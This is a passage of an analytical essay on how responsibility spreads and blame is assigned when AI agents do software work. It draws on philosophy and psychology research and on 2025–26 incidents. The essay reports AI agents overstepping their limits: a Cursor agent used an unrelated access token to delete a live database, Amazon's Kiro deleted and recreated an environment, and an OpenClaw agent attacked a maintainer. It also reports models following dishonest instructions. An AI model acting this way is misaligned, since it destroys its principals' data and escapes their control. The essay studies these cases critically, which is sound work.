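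But the manager can't fill the whole vacuum, because the formal definition applies to each decision separately, and understanding the staffing doesn't mean understanding the account merge. If the finance director asks why the Leeds branch's account was merged into York's, the manager can explain why nobody checked the matching rule but can't defend the rule itself.

The manager may also not have known how long a proper check takes. A report that counts approvals looks healthy when each check takes 4 minutes, and a builder who needs 40 may not want to admit it. The manager may be at fault for not asking, but not having asked weakens the claim that they understood the arrangement. In some companies, nobody chose the pace. Faros also says that AI became the main author of code without most organisations deciding that it should. If ten managers each allow a few agents, the reviewer may face 60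 changes a day, a total that none of the managers planned.

The objection still applies at Bashi AI, where it is easy to see who set the pace. Manji, the startup's technical lead, set priorities for two engineers and ran many agents in parallel. Apart from routine updates by a bot, all 263 changes to the main version of the product between 3 and 16 October 2026 had passed the required test and had an approval from an account other than the author's. For 71 of them, the only valid approval came from an agent using Manji's account. Manji had made some of these approval decisions personally and left others to the agents, but kept no record of which.

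The number of approvals was not extreme. On days when the engineers approved anything, each gave a median of 6.5 approvals that remained valid, about half the specialist's H in the worked example, though they also wrote code and sometimes had to approve a change again after an update. Even when the volume is well short of impossible, delegation can therefore leave it unclear whether anyone understood a change.

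A careful reviewer's understanding can also get lost after the review. One engineer approved two changes on the condition that someone first fix a figure that would otherwise be wrongly accepted as valid. The platform recorded these as ordinary approvals, and both changes went in through Manji's account without the fix.

Manji has explained in unusual detail how the team worked, including the decision to let agents submit approvals. But that explanation can't establish who decided to accept any one of the 71 changes.

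## Why people feel less responsible when work is shared

At Bashi AI, Manji and the agents shared the work of approving changes. People often call responsibility in such cases "diffused", a word that covers two problems with different causes. The problem of many hands comes from how an organisation divides its work, and makes it hard for others to work out who should answer for a mistake. Diffusion of responsibility is a psychological effect in which people tend to feel less responsible when others, or a machine, share the task.

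People can feel less responsible for a mistake even when it is easy to trace, and vice versa. If ten people had edited a matching rule, all ten might feel guilty about a bad merge while the finance director still couldn't tell whose edit caused it. A builder whose name is on every log entry may still feel that the agent did the damage. A clearer record would help the director find the right editor, but it might not make the builder check the next merge more carefully.

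### Finding individuals among many hands

The standard account of many hands comes from the political theorist Dennis Thompson's *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). Like Bovens, Thompson preferred judging individuals to blaming the person at the top or everyone together. He held officials responsible if their conduct helped cause the outcome and they acted freely and knowingly. Officials' excuses typically deny one of these conditions. For example, an official may argue that the decision would have gone through anyway, or that they had no choice.

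Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, points out that a leader who publicly "takes responsibility" for a failure typically suffers few consequences, and that the search for others who were responsible often stops there. He adds that holding only the organisation responsible treats all its members as equally guilty or equally innocent, whatever each of them did.

To identify the individuals responsible, Thompson suggests describing the failure more specifically. For example, the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 workers and releasing nearly 5 million barrels of oil. Perhaps no individual caused the environmental damage as a whole, but investigators are more likely to find out who neglected the usual safety precautions. Thompson also argues that executives cannot always plead ignorance, because some kinds of mistake are so common in organisations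 that any competent executive should plan for them, even without knowing which team will make one.

This approach works well for the hypothetical merge of duplicate accounts. "Who lost the invoices?" is too broad a question to have one answer, but the company could probably answer the narrower question of which manager let an agent change live accounts without a test. That manager couldn't have known that the agent would confuse Leeds with York, but should have expected somebody to type a vague instruction eventually.

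Thompson concedes that even after investigators have blamed everyone for exactly what they did, the harm may be much greater than all the individual faults put together. A vague sentence and an overly broad permission are small faults, yet the merge damaged 310 accounts. Thompson proposes appointing specific people to monitor how the organisation works, so that if it fails again, someone will have neglected a definite duty. Thompson notes that this solution to the problem of many hands involves even more people, although their duties are clearer.

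### Nissenbaum's four barriers

In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea of many hands to computing and described three other barriers to accountability. She held that people are to blame for a harm if their faulty action caused it, and that accountable people step forward to answer for such harms. She worried that when computers were involved, nobody would step forward, either because they were honestly puzzled or because they wanted to avoid blame. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, revisits all four barriers for machine learning.

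The remarks about the merge in this table are invented.

| Barrier | What becomes unclear | What someone might say about the merge |
|---|---|---|
| Many hands | Who caused the harm | "I only gave the agent access" |
| Bugs | Whether anyone was at fault | "All matching software makes some errors" |
| The computer as scapegoat | Which person should answer | "The agent did it" |
| Ownership without liability | Whether the product's owner must pay | "The licence terms exclude this" |

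Nissenbaum found many hands at several levels of a computer system. Different groups of engineers write different parts of a program, the program depends on other programs, and the hardware can fail too. Even an AI developer who seems to work alone often relies on the work of many others. Cooper and colleagues point out that developers commonly build on models that someone else has trained, and that these models are themselves the work of many people.

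"Bugs" are a barrier to accountability because people regard them as a natural hazard of software. But an error that once counted as bad luck can count as negligence when better tools for finding it become available. According to Cooper and colleagues, machine learning has also had the opposite effect, because developers can more plausibly present errors as part of how a statistical system works. In their example, if a system that detects tumours with 94% accuracy misses one, the developers can say that they expected some errors and that the system is performing as promised.

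The agent in the account merge handled 3,690 of the 4,000 accounts correctly (about 92%), and its defenders could make the same argument. But a person has to decide that an error rate is acceptable, and nobody at the wholesale company did. The errors also weren't random, and the finance department could have predicted the ones that involved branches of one chain.

Nissenbaum compared making a computer the scapegoat to blaming the bullet in a shooting. The bullet helped cause the death but had no intentions. Cooper and colleagues also describe the reverse, in which a manufacturer blames the user for misusing a system whose proper use was never clear. They cite accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot. A company that sells an agent could blame a builder just as easily.

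Cooper and colleagues attribute these barriers to how companies make software, how institutions adopt it, and the mystique around it, not to anything inherent in software. They point out that many researchers treated discrimination by algorithms as something to correct, when they could have dismissed it as a bug or an unavoidable property of AI, and that people came to expect more of developers. They also call the difficulty of tracing harm through reused models "an addressable technical challenge". The software for finding an agent's faulty step sometimes succeeds, which suggests that they are right in principle. But it still misses the step about half the time or more, so companies probably can't rely on a technical solution yet.

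### Can an arrangement leave nobody to answer?

Philosophers call a harm that someone ought to answer for, but nobody properly can, a "responsibility gap". Thompson, like Cooper and colleagues, thinks such gaps are rare, because a careful enough search, or better institutions, will usually produce someone who can answer. Nguyen and colleagues disagree, and call an arrangement that leaves nobody to answer "constitutive unaccountability".

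One argument is that being accountable is a status, like being a company director. Knowing a lot about business doesn't make someone a director, because an institution has to confer the position. Institutions also confer accountability, and they choose people they expect to be able to justify their conduct, accept judgement and face consequences. If nobody in an arrangement can do these things, there is no one to hold accountable.

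Nguyen and colleagues identified 20 such conditions from 15 academic papers and 27 interviews with technical, legal and social experts on AI, and wrote a question to test for each. Some conditions concern people, such as a manager who is formally responsible for a system but has no authority to intervene. Others concern the technology, such as an agent that works faster than anyone can supervise.

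The researchers found 17 of the conditions in OpenClaw, but this does not show that accountability was impossible. They describe OpenClaw as the most autonomous publicly documented agent and acknowledge that choosing it may partly explain the high count. The three conditions they did not detect were people deferring to the AI's judgement, people claiming that it was too complex to govern, and commercial pressure to neglect accountability. The first and third seem quite likely at a company that uses agents to save money, so such a company might have conditions that were not detected in OpenClaw.

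The incident in which an OpenClaw agent attacked a software maintainer also fits Thompson's view better than theirs. Nobody could identify the agent's operator for over a week, but someone had installed the agent, given it accounts and left it running. By Thompson's criteria, that person's conduct helped to cause the attack, and a competent operator should have expected an unsupervised agent to do some harm. The problem seems to have been identifying the responsible person rather than a gap in responsibility.

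Nguyen and colleagues could reply that a hidden operator is little use to the maintainer. That is fair as a point about accountability in Bovens's sense, but it doesn't show that nobody was morally responsible. The two sides are partly answering different questions, and each seems right about the question it is answering.

The claim of impossibility also weakens as the paper goes on. Nguyen and colleagues place the conditions on a continuum. At one end, existing measures are enough to restore accountability. In the middle, restoring it would require changing the law, the rules or the incentives. Accountability is impossible in principle only at the far end, where every candidate lacks the necessary capacities, as when people try to punish an AI that can't experience punishment. Nissenbaum would agree that computers can't bear blame, and so would one of the interviewees, a computer science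 professor, who observed that if a dog bites you, you sue its owner.

Nguyen and colleagues consider the dilution of responsibility within a single organisation relatively fixable, and suggest allocating responsibility clearly and improving tracking. The wholesale company therefore can't use their theory as an excuse for not having decided who answers for its agents.

### Bystanders and the feeling of responsibility

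The psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané began their research on diffusion of responsibility after the murder of Kitty Genovese in 1964, which dozens of witnesses had reportedly ignored. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), they had students overhear what sounded like another participant having an epileptic seizure. Each student believed that either nobody else, one other person, or four other people could hear it. The students couldn't see these others, so they couldn't copy their reactions.

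The textbook chapter *Bystander apathy* reports that 85% of the students who thought they were the only listener responded to a seizure, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening. Oddly Psychology's *Bystander Effect* gives 62% for the condition in between. Students who thought others were listening also felt less personally responsible and were slower to report the seizure.

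These figures describe each person's chance of helping, but the victim cares whether anyone helps. If five people hear a seizure and each independently has a 31% chance of responding, the chance that at least one responds is 1 − 0.69⁵, or about 84%. For two listeners with a 62% chance each, it is 1 − 0.38², or about 86%. Both are almost the same as the 85% for a single listener. People in a real emergency affect each other's reactions, so this is only a rough guide, but it shows that each person can become much less likely to help without the victim being any worse off.

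Philpot, Liebst and colleagues examined security-camera footage of public conflicts in the Netherlands, South Africa and the United Kingdom in *Would I be Helped?*. At least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten conflicts, and typically three or four did, according to Discover Society's *The Helpful Bystander* (2019). PsyPost's *Cross-national CCTV footage reveals that bystanders intervene in 9 out of 10* notes that the footage came from areas with many bars and nightclubs, where alcohol may have affected people's judgement of the risk. The study was also correlational, so it can't show what the same people would have done alone. It undermines the popular lesson that a crowd will just stand and watch, but it doesn't contradict Darley and Latané, who measured something different.

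Other research suggests that the effect is real but uneven. *Encouraging bystander helping behaviour in a violent incident*, a virtual-reality study, cites a review of 105 independent results and describes the effect of group size as well verified. It also mentions a rival explanation, that people help those who share their identity. In one experiment, football fans were more likely to help an injured stranger who wore their own club's shirt. In *Bystanders' Intention to Intervene in a Street Harassment Scenario*, people were more likely to say they would call the police or help the victim if they were the only bystander, but being alone did not make them more likely to say they would confront the harasser or ask others for help.

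Office work is not much like the emergencies in Latané and Darley's model. EBSCO's *Bystander intervention and social psychology* explains that, in this model, a person must notice an event, interpret it as an emergency and then decide that they are responsible for acting. Diffusion of responsibility affects the last step. In the account merge, most colleagues would not get that far, because they receive no notice that an invoice has disappeared. A message to a whole team is a closer comparison. *Prosocial priming and bystander effect in an online context* suggests that diffusion could explain why people fail to answer requests e-mailed to several recipients. An alert about a strange merge sent to everyone with access to the platform could go unanswered for the same reason.

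### When a machine does the task

An AI agent differs from a bystander because nobody expects it to step forward and take responsibility, but delegating to one could still change how people behave. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this in a series of experiments, published in *Nature* as *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*.

In one experiment, 597 people saw ten die rolls on a screen and reported the results. They earned one cent for reporting a one, two cents for a two, and so on, which meant they could earn more by lying. Some reported the numbers themselves, while others instructed a simple program to report them. The researchers compared three ways of giving instructions.

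| Method | What participants did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| No delegation | Reported each roll themselves | About 95% |
| Rules | Chose the number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Examples | Chose one of three sets of data to train the program | About 50% |
| Goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In a second experiment, 801 people chose between delegating and reporting the rolls themselves. About half delegated, and their honesty followed almost the same pattern.

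Köbis and colleagues attribute this to people's reluctance to see themselves as dishonest. A participant who writes a rule has to state the lie, for example by telling the program to report a six whenever the die shows a one. Turning a dial towards profit lets the participant leave the false reports to the program and pretend not to know how it will make the money.

The percentages depend partly on the choices available. The dial had seven positions, and the researchers counted only the one at the accuracy end as honest. Someone who set it at random would have counted as honest about 14% of the time, close to the observed 15%. Different labels on the dial produced similar results, and independent participants mostly understood what the sets of examples would make the program do. The overall pattern is probably real, but the difference between 50% and 15% is harder to interpret.

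Plain-language instructions, the kind a builder would use, had a smaller effect. Another 390 people each wrote instructions for a human and for an AI to report die rolls for them. By the participants' own classification, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, similar to the result for rules. The researchers found no clear evidence that people asked the AI to cheat more than they asked the human. In a similar experiment about declaring income for tax, participants intended the AI to declare slightly less of their income (82.9%) than the human (85.0%).

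People therefore seem to behave worse when they can leave the unpleasant part of a task vague, whether or not a machine does it. The builder in the account merge didn't want to cheat anyone, so the experiments don't directly predict their behavior. Still, "merge the duplicate customer accounts" is more like the dial than a rule, since it states a goal and leaves the method to the agent. The builder can truthfully say that they never asked for Leeds to become part of York. If they had written the matching rule themselves, they would have had to think about which accounts it covered, and the result would have been harder to disown.

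Human and machine agents differed much more in how often they followed dishonest instructions. When participants asked for as much cheating as possible, human agents complied about 25 to 40% of the time, even though refusing cost them money. The AI models complied about 60 to 95% of the time. These were older models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and current ones may refuse more often. But the result illustrates a benefit of sharing work with people, who have a conscience and may object. In the old merge, a developer could have refused to run an untested script on live accounts.

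These experiments measured behaviour. Köbis and colleagues also asked participants about their moral emotions but found no clear interpretation of the answers. The study is therefore good evidence that how people delegate affects their honesty, but much weaker evidence that delegators feel less responsible.

### Control, worry and the sense of agency

Psychologists use "sense of agency" to mean the feeling of controlling one's actions and their results. *Rethinking personhood and agency* (2026) stresses that this feeling can be wrong: people sometimes feel in control when they aren't, and sometimes feel no control over an outcome they played a central part in causing. The article suggests that users may lose some of their sense of agency as AI systems come to look more like agents. If so, a builder might sincerely feel that they only watched a merge that their own instruction started.

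*AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* (2026) reports a study in which 300 people each read a story about a legal decision where AI played a small, moderate or large part, then gave ratings from 1 to 7. Their average sense of owning the decision was 5.66 when AI played a small part and 3.88 when it played a large one. Their sense of control fell from 5.07 to 3.32. The responsibility they assigned to the human fell from 5.56 to 3.87, while the AI's rose from 1.99 to 4.76.

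But the stories described how much authority the human had and how far they could intervene, so readers who gave a less powerful human less responsibility may have been judging the story correctly. Reading about a decision is also different from making one. The experiment doesn't show that a builder with full control over an agent would feel less responsible than they should.

By contrast, *When AI works, employees worry* (2026) argues that employees who delegate to AI hand over only the task and remain accountable for the result, whereas delegating to a colleague normally transfers some of the responsibility for monitoring and correcting the work. The study therefore predicts that employees will keep worrying about whether the AI has overlooked something. If so, a conscientious builder might feel *more* burdened after delegating to an agent than after asking a developer to do the same job.

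### Product managers who say they still answer

For *Product Manager Practices for Delegating Work to Generative AI*, Ulloa, Butler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 885 product managers at Microsoft and interviewed 15 of them. Product managers decide what a software product should do and coordinate the people who make it, so they were used to delegating before they had AI. Accountability was one of their main considerations in choosing what to hand over to AI.

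One manager who had delegated a newsletter to AI said the AI was "now responsible but I am still accountable". The newsletter went out under the manager's name, and any mistakes would reflect badly on them. Another manager insisted that "accountability must not be delegated to non-human actors". The managers were more willing to delegate work they had little to answer for, such as formatting, than to delegate specifications.

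Many of the managers' comments in Ulloa and colleagues' study contradict the idea that people feel less responsible once a machine does the work. The study doesn't establish how common this attitude was, though, because the researchers grouped the comments into themes and did not count them. Only 17% of the managers who received the survey completed it, and they all worked for one company that sells AI and strongly encourages its staff to use it. The researchers worked for the same company, so the managers also had good reason to say that they take responsibility for their work.

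Some other answers suggest that feeling responsible isn't always enough. Of the managers who did not supervise others, 67% said they were aware of ethical problems with AI, such as bias and misinformation, but only 49% said they regularly took steps to reduce them. One participant complained of having to improve the work of colleagues who obviously used AI without revising the results. Those colleagues might also have said, if asked, that they were accountable for their work.

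These comments are easy to reconcile with the die-roll experiments. A product manager's colleagues can see whose name is on a newsletter and will remember if it was bad. The experiments' participants were strangers doing a small online task for a few cents. The managers could also choose which tasks to delegate, and they tended to keep the most important ones. Diffusion of responsibility is probably weakest when people have their name on the result, have a reputation to protect and can check the work. A builder with an agent may meet the first two conditions but be unable to check the work.

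### Fewer hands or nobody's speciality?

If sharing work makes people feel less responsible, merging four jobs into one should make the person doing it feel more responsible. The finance director has one person to ask, and that person can't assume an architect will catch the mistake. Darley and Latané's results support this prediction, since students who thought they were alone felt more responsible and were more likely to act. Thompson's argument also supports it, because people with fewer collaborators find it harder to overlook their own part in an outcome. The manager felt accountable for the newsletter because only one name was on it.

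However, a builder still shares the work. Combining the jobs replaces three colleagues whom the builder could have named and talked to with more distant contributors, such as the company that trained the model. On Cooper and colleagues' account of many hands, this could make the causes of a mistake harder to trace, even though fewer people work on the merge itself.

A builder also may not feel equally responsible for all four jobs. Ulloa and colleagues found that product managers were reluctant to delegate tasks that were central to their professional identity and quick to delegate those that weren't. One former journalist, for example, wouldn't let AI write for them. Similarly, a builder who trained as an analyst might word a requirement with great care but leave the testing entirely to the agent, so that nobody takes the pride in testing that a developer once did. The builder may not realize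 what they are missing, either. Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026), in *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, report that people often misjudge the limits of their own knowledge and so delegate poorly. They also warn that badly defined roles can blur who has the authority to decide.

Fewer people also means fewer chances to catch a mistake. Suppose that sharing the old merge made all four people complacent, so that each had only a 40% chance of spotting the problem with the branches. If they checked independently, the chance that at least one would spot it would be 1 − 0.6⁴, or about 87%. A lone builder would have to be 87% likely to spot it to do as well. Feeling more responsible might raise the builder's chance from 40% to 60%, but it can't supply knowledge of how chains of shops pay their bills. The advantage of four people is probably smaller in practice, because real colleagues don't work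 independently and some would trust the others to catch the problem, but it would have to be much smaller before the builder did better.

Merging jobs can also spread responsibility for the platform as a whole. When only administrators could change live accounts, an administrator who noticed a strange record knew that it was their problem. If thirty people can now change accounts through agents, each of them may assume that somebody else's agent changed the record for a good reason. One product manager at Microsoft predicted that managers and engineers would "meet in the middle and swap a lot of accountabilities". During such a swap, each side may believe that the other still has a particular duty. The research on shared identity also raises the possibility, untested in this setting, that developers helped each other partly because they were all developers, and that a builder has no comparable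 group to turn to.

None of these studies compares merged jobs with separate ones, so any answer is tentative. Merging jobs probably makes people feel more responsible for the tasks they start, at least when their names are attached, and less responsible for checks outside their speciality and for whatever everyone shares. A company could test this fairly cheaply by planting a known problem, such as the branches, in a copy of its data and giving the same data merge to single builders and to teams of four specialists, all using agents. It would then ask the participants which parts they felt responsible for and compare their answers with what they had checked. If the builders accepted responsibility for the whole merge but had never opened the matching rule, the problem would be a lack of knowledge or time, and reminding them that they were accountable would not solve it.

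## After the incident: how blame is placed

If the finance director starts with the builder, that choice already steers the inquiry. After an incident, companies usually put together a timeline, settle on a cause, tell other people what happened, and repair something, in that order. Blame can shift at each step, even if everyone involved is honest.

Who gets blamed can depend on where the timeline of the incident begins. The builder comes first if it begins with the instruction to merge accounts, but an administrator comes first if it begins a month earlier, when the administrator let agents act with a user's full permissions. Most outcomes have many causes, so settling on one is partly a choice, and people tend to choose one that they can fix or that is somebody else's responsibility. Companies then reduce the cause in public statements to a phrase such as "user error", which outsiders can't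 check. The repair is often better evidence of what a company believes, because repairs cost money. A company that blames one careless employee and then restricts everyone's permissions probably doesn't think the employee was the whole problem.

### Amazon and the Kiro agent

In mid-December 2025, part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, was interrupted for 13 hours. The Financial Times reported the interruption in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to GeekWire's summary of the report, they said engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes, and that the agent's solution was to "delete and recreate the environment". Several employees told the newspaper that this was the second disruption in recent months to involve AI tools. A senior AWS employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable" and said engineers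 had let the agent resolve a problem without intervening.

Amazon replied sharply in a public statement, blaming "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and saying the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. Only one service had failed, a tool that helps customers track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer had asked about it. A spokesperson told The Stack, a technology news site, that Kiro requests authorisation by default before it acts. In this case, an engineer had used a role with broader permissions than expected, which the spokesperson called "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue".

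These accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. The newspaper's sources described what the agent did, and Amazon described the permissions that made it possible. Under the test that Porter and colleagues borrow from legal theory, the agent's action, the permissions and the engineers' decision not to intervene can all be causes. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same role could have deleted the environment by hand, but that doesn't mean an engineer would have. Amazon's statement did not mention the reported deletion.

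The phrase "user error" also leaves unclear who was at fault. The user was apparently the engineer, but someone else may have set up the role, and Amazon did not say who had expected it to have narrower permissions. Amazon sells Kiro as well as using it, so it had a commercial reason to blame the user rather than the product. The newspaper's sources were anonymous, so readers can't judge their motives.

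Amazon's fixes suggest a broader cause than the one badly configured role it blamed. AWS introduced safeguards including mandatory peer review for access to production. If the role had been the only problem, correcting it would have been enough. The Stack pointed out that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers an agent's access as well as a person's.

The two sides also disagreed about the second disruption. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had taken place elsewhere in Amazon. A reader of the original statement could easily have concluded that there was no second event, when Amazon was only disputing which part of the company had the problem.

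Amazon says it has reviewed incidents for more than two decades through an internal process called Correction of Error. That process may have established exactly who did what in December, but outsiders seldom see such findings. The Stack estimates that AWS publishes only about one full post-mortem (a written analysis of an incident) a year.

### The retail outages and the deleted phrase

In March 2026 a similar argument broke out over Amazon's retail website after it had four high-severity incidents in a single week. During one of them, shoppers couldn't check out or see their account information and product prices for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) recounts what the Financial Times and CNBC learned from internal documents. A document for a weekly operations meeting at first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going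 back to the third quarter of 2025. Somebody deleted that reference before the meeting, but the Financial Times saw both versions.

The deleted text may have been a guess that the writers later found they couldn't support. It's also possible that somebody didn't want AI tools listed as a possible cause, because Amazon had been urging its engineers to use them. The two versions of the document don't show which explanation is right. Either way, if people at the meeting saw only the later version, whoever deleted the text had partly chosen the cause for them by leaving one fewer to discuss.

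Amazon answered that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools, and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki page. Amazon still said that the cause was "unrelated to AI", and that its systems had let an engineering team's error spread further than it should have.

This is hard to accept as stated. If the engineer would not have made the change without the tool's advice, the advice was a cause, even if a poor one to single out. So was the old wiki page, which somebody may have had a duty to update. Amazon makes a better point about its own systems, and is more candid than in its statement about December, when it accepts that one person's mistake should not have done so much damage.

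Amazon's statement and the deleted phrase could also both be correct, because Amazon was describing outages from one week, while the draft covered a pattern over several months. A company can deny that AI caused a particular outage without addressing whether AI-assisted changes had been making outages more common.

The two sets of incidents also left some confusion about which new rules Amazon had introduced.

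| Measure | Where it comes from | Amazon's public position |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory peer review for production access at AWS | Amazon's statement about December | Confirmed |
| Updated internal guidance after the wiki error | Amazon's statement about March | Confirmed |
| New approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools | News reports in March | Denied |
| "Controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop | A note by a senior vice-president, Dave Treadwell, reported by CNBC | Not addressed in the March statement |

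Treadwell also wrote that the company had not fully established best practices and safeguards for generative AI. Roytburg concludes that AI-assisted changes would now get more scrutiny, whatever Amazon calls it. That is plausible, but extra checks on all critical changes would not be a rule specifically for people who use AI, so Amazon's denial may also be accurate.

Extra checks can also turn into the ritual review that Romanchuk and Bondar describe. In *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, Nolan (2026) reports that an Amazon engineer told Fortune some colleagues relied on AI so much that they had stopped reviewing code. This is one anonymous person's impression. Roytburg mentions that Amazon had cut about 30,000 corporate jobs since October, but nobody has shown that the cuts contributed to the outages. An inquiry whose timeline begins with the engineer reading the wiki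 advice would not show whether they did.

### PocketOS and the agent's confession

Amazon itself controlled the agent, the permissions and most of the information, whereas PocketOS, a small firm that makes software for car-rental businesses, depended on several suppliers. On 24 April 2026, PocketOS lost its live database in nine seconds. The next day its founder, Jer Crane, published a long account titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

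The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a problem with a login credential. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The volume turned out to hold the live database. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know it could also delete data.

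Crane blamed Cursor because the safeguards it advertised did not work. Crane criticized Railway more harshly, for carrying out the deletion without asking for confirmation, issuing tokens that were far too powerful, and keeping backups in the same place as the data. Crane deferred the question of Anthropic's responsibility. Crane wrote little in the post about PocketOS's own part, although somebody there had left a powerful token where the agent could read it, and the firm had relied on backups whose limits Railway had documented.

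Railway gave its side in a post by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The request carried a valid token, so Railway's software treated it like any other. Crane had said tokens could not be restricted. Abdelwahab says narrower ones existed and this one had the widest access possible, but he concedes that Railway's design did not make the choice obvious. A person who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a program that sent the same command directly had no such window. Railway has since added one, so customers can undo a deletion whether a person or a program sends the command.

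The apparent extent of the loss also changed after blame had spread. When Crane wrote the post, the newest usable backup appeared to be three months old. Railway then recovered the data, and Abdelwahab explained that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that everything was apparently restored. Railway's design was still dangerous, but the loss that had made the story so alarming turned out not to be permanent.

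Outsiders blamed different causes. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-written entry in a public incident monitor, attributes the harm to the agent's "autonomous decision". Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* partly blames a decision to give the agent access to production. According to Crane, nobody knowingly made that decision. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their roles.

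The most widely quoted evidence was the agent's explanation. When Crane asked why it had deleted the volume, it listed the rules it had broken and said it had guessed instead of checking. Crane called this a confession. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* is rightly more sceptical, because a language model generates such text from its training and the conversation so far. An angry question about broken rules is likely to produce an apology that lists broken rules. The text may be accurate, and the part about the instructions can be checked against them, but it is weak evidence of what led to the deletion. It also leaves out the suppliers and the person who stored the token.

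Some users blame themselves instead. Nolan describes how Claude Code destroyed a live system, including a database with years of course data, while the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using it to update a website. A small setup mistake on a new laptop had left the software unable to identify the real system. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS and wrote that he had "over-relied" on the agent by letting it make and carry out changes from start to finish. The technical events were similar to those at PocketOS, but the two accounts assign blame in almost opposite ways.

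### The Swedish television series

In October 2026 an AI agent was blamed for a mistake it may not have made. The Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet, citing unnamed sources, reported that the production company Mastiff had given an agent access to its server, and that the agent had erased the fully edited second season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality show due to start on 22 November. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed a "technical breakdown" but did not know of any AI involvement (Örn, 2026, *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*).

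TV4's explanation then became more definite. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, quotes its programme director, Mia Lindqvist, as saying that no AI agent had "acted independently", that the human factor was to blame, and that the big problem was Mastiff's failed backup. Landymore noted that a person could still have made the mistake while using an agent. By 19 October, TV4 had investigated and found human error with no AI involved, according to Priestley (2026) in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*.

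The first account, which blamed an AI agent, was hard to retract. *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season* (Prada, 2026) reports TV4's finding of human error under the headline, then tells the story as if an agent had deleted the season. The show's host had already joked that AI would be the death of him. People had also read about several real deletions by agents that year, so another one was easy to believe.

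TV4's finding is the best evidence available, but it is weak. TV4 attributed the loss to "human error" without specifying the act or the person, and it was explaining a failure at its own supplier. The lack of a working backup is more useful to know about. With one, Mastiff could have restored the season within days, and hardly anyone would have cared who or what deleted the original.

The table sets out whom or what each party named.

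| Incident | Party | Named as the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, December 2025 | The newspaper's sources | Kiro's changes, and engineers who did not intervene |
| Amazon, December 2025 | Amazon | User error in access controls |
| Amazon, March 2026 | First draft of an internal document | AI-assisted changes, as one factor in a longer pattern |
| Amazon, March 2026 | Amazon | An engineer's error, which its systems let spread |
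| PocketOS, April 2026 | Crane | Cursor, Railway and the design of the backups |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Railway | The agent's action, an overly broad token and Railway's own old interface |
| Swedish series, October 2026 | Aftonbladet's sources | An AI agent that Mastiff let into its server |
| Swedish series, October 2026 | TV4 | Human error and Mastiff's failed backup |

Most parties blamed something other than their own product or decisions. Railway was a partial exception, and it could also make the most obvious repair. These few incidents made the news, so they can't show what companies normally do. Inquiries that get no press coverage may be fairer, or they may just blame the employee closest to the incident.

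### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, who had only limited control over it. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the people inside, except that here a person absorbs the impact and the technology's reputation survives.

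One of Elish's cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel led the operators to think it was closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve. Another case is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, who had little practice at flying by hand at that altitude, suddenly had to take over. Accounts of both accidents focused on human error. Elish argues that such accounts understate how much the system's design shaped what the operators could see and do, without claiming that the operators did everything right.

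Someone is in a moral crumple zone only if they are blamed for a failure they had little control over. The public can't tell how much control Amazon's engineer had in December. If the engineer inherited a badly configured role and had no reason to suspect it, blaming "user error" is close to what Elish describes. If the engineer saw the permissions and switched off Kiro's requests for authorisation, "user error" fairly describes at least part of what happened.

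The builder in the duplicate-accounts case had more control than the pilots of flight 447, who could not choose when to take over. The builder decided to start the merge and could have asked to see the matching rule. But the builder couldn't have judged the technical parts of the work, and someone else had decided that no second person needed to judge them. Blaming the builder for all 310 wrong merges would protect both the agent and that decision. Elish's idea is a useful warning against this, as long as it isn't used to excuse everyone who works near a machine.

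The PocketOS case also shows that the person nearest the mistake doesn't always take the blame. Crane owned the company and could tell the story first, to a large audience. An employee whose manager writes the statement doesn't have that advantage.

### How observers divide the blame

Elish's argument relies on historical cases. Psychologists have tested part of it by giving people stories about accidents and asking who was to blame, and their results don't all agree.

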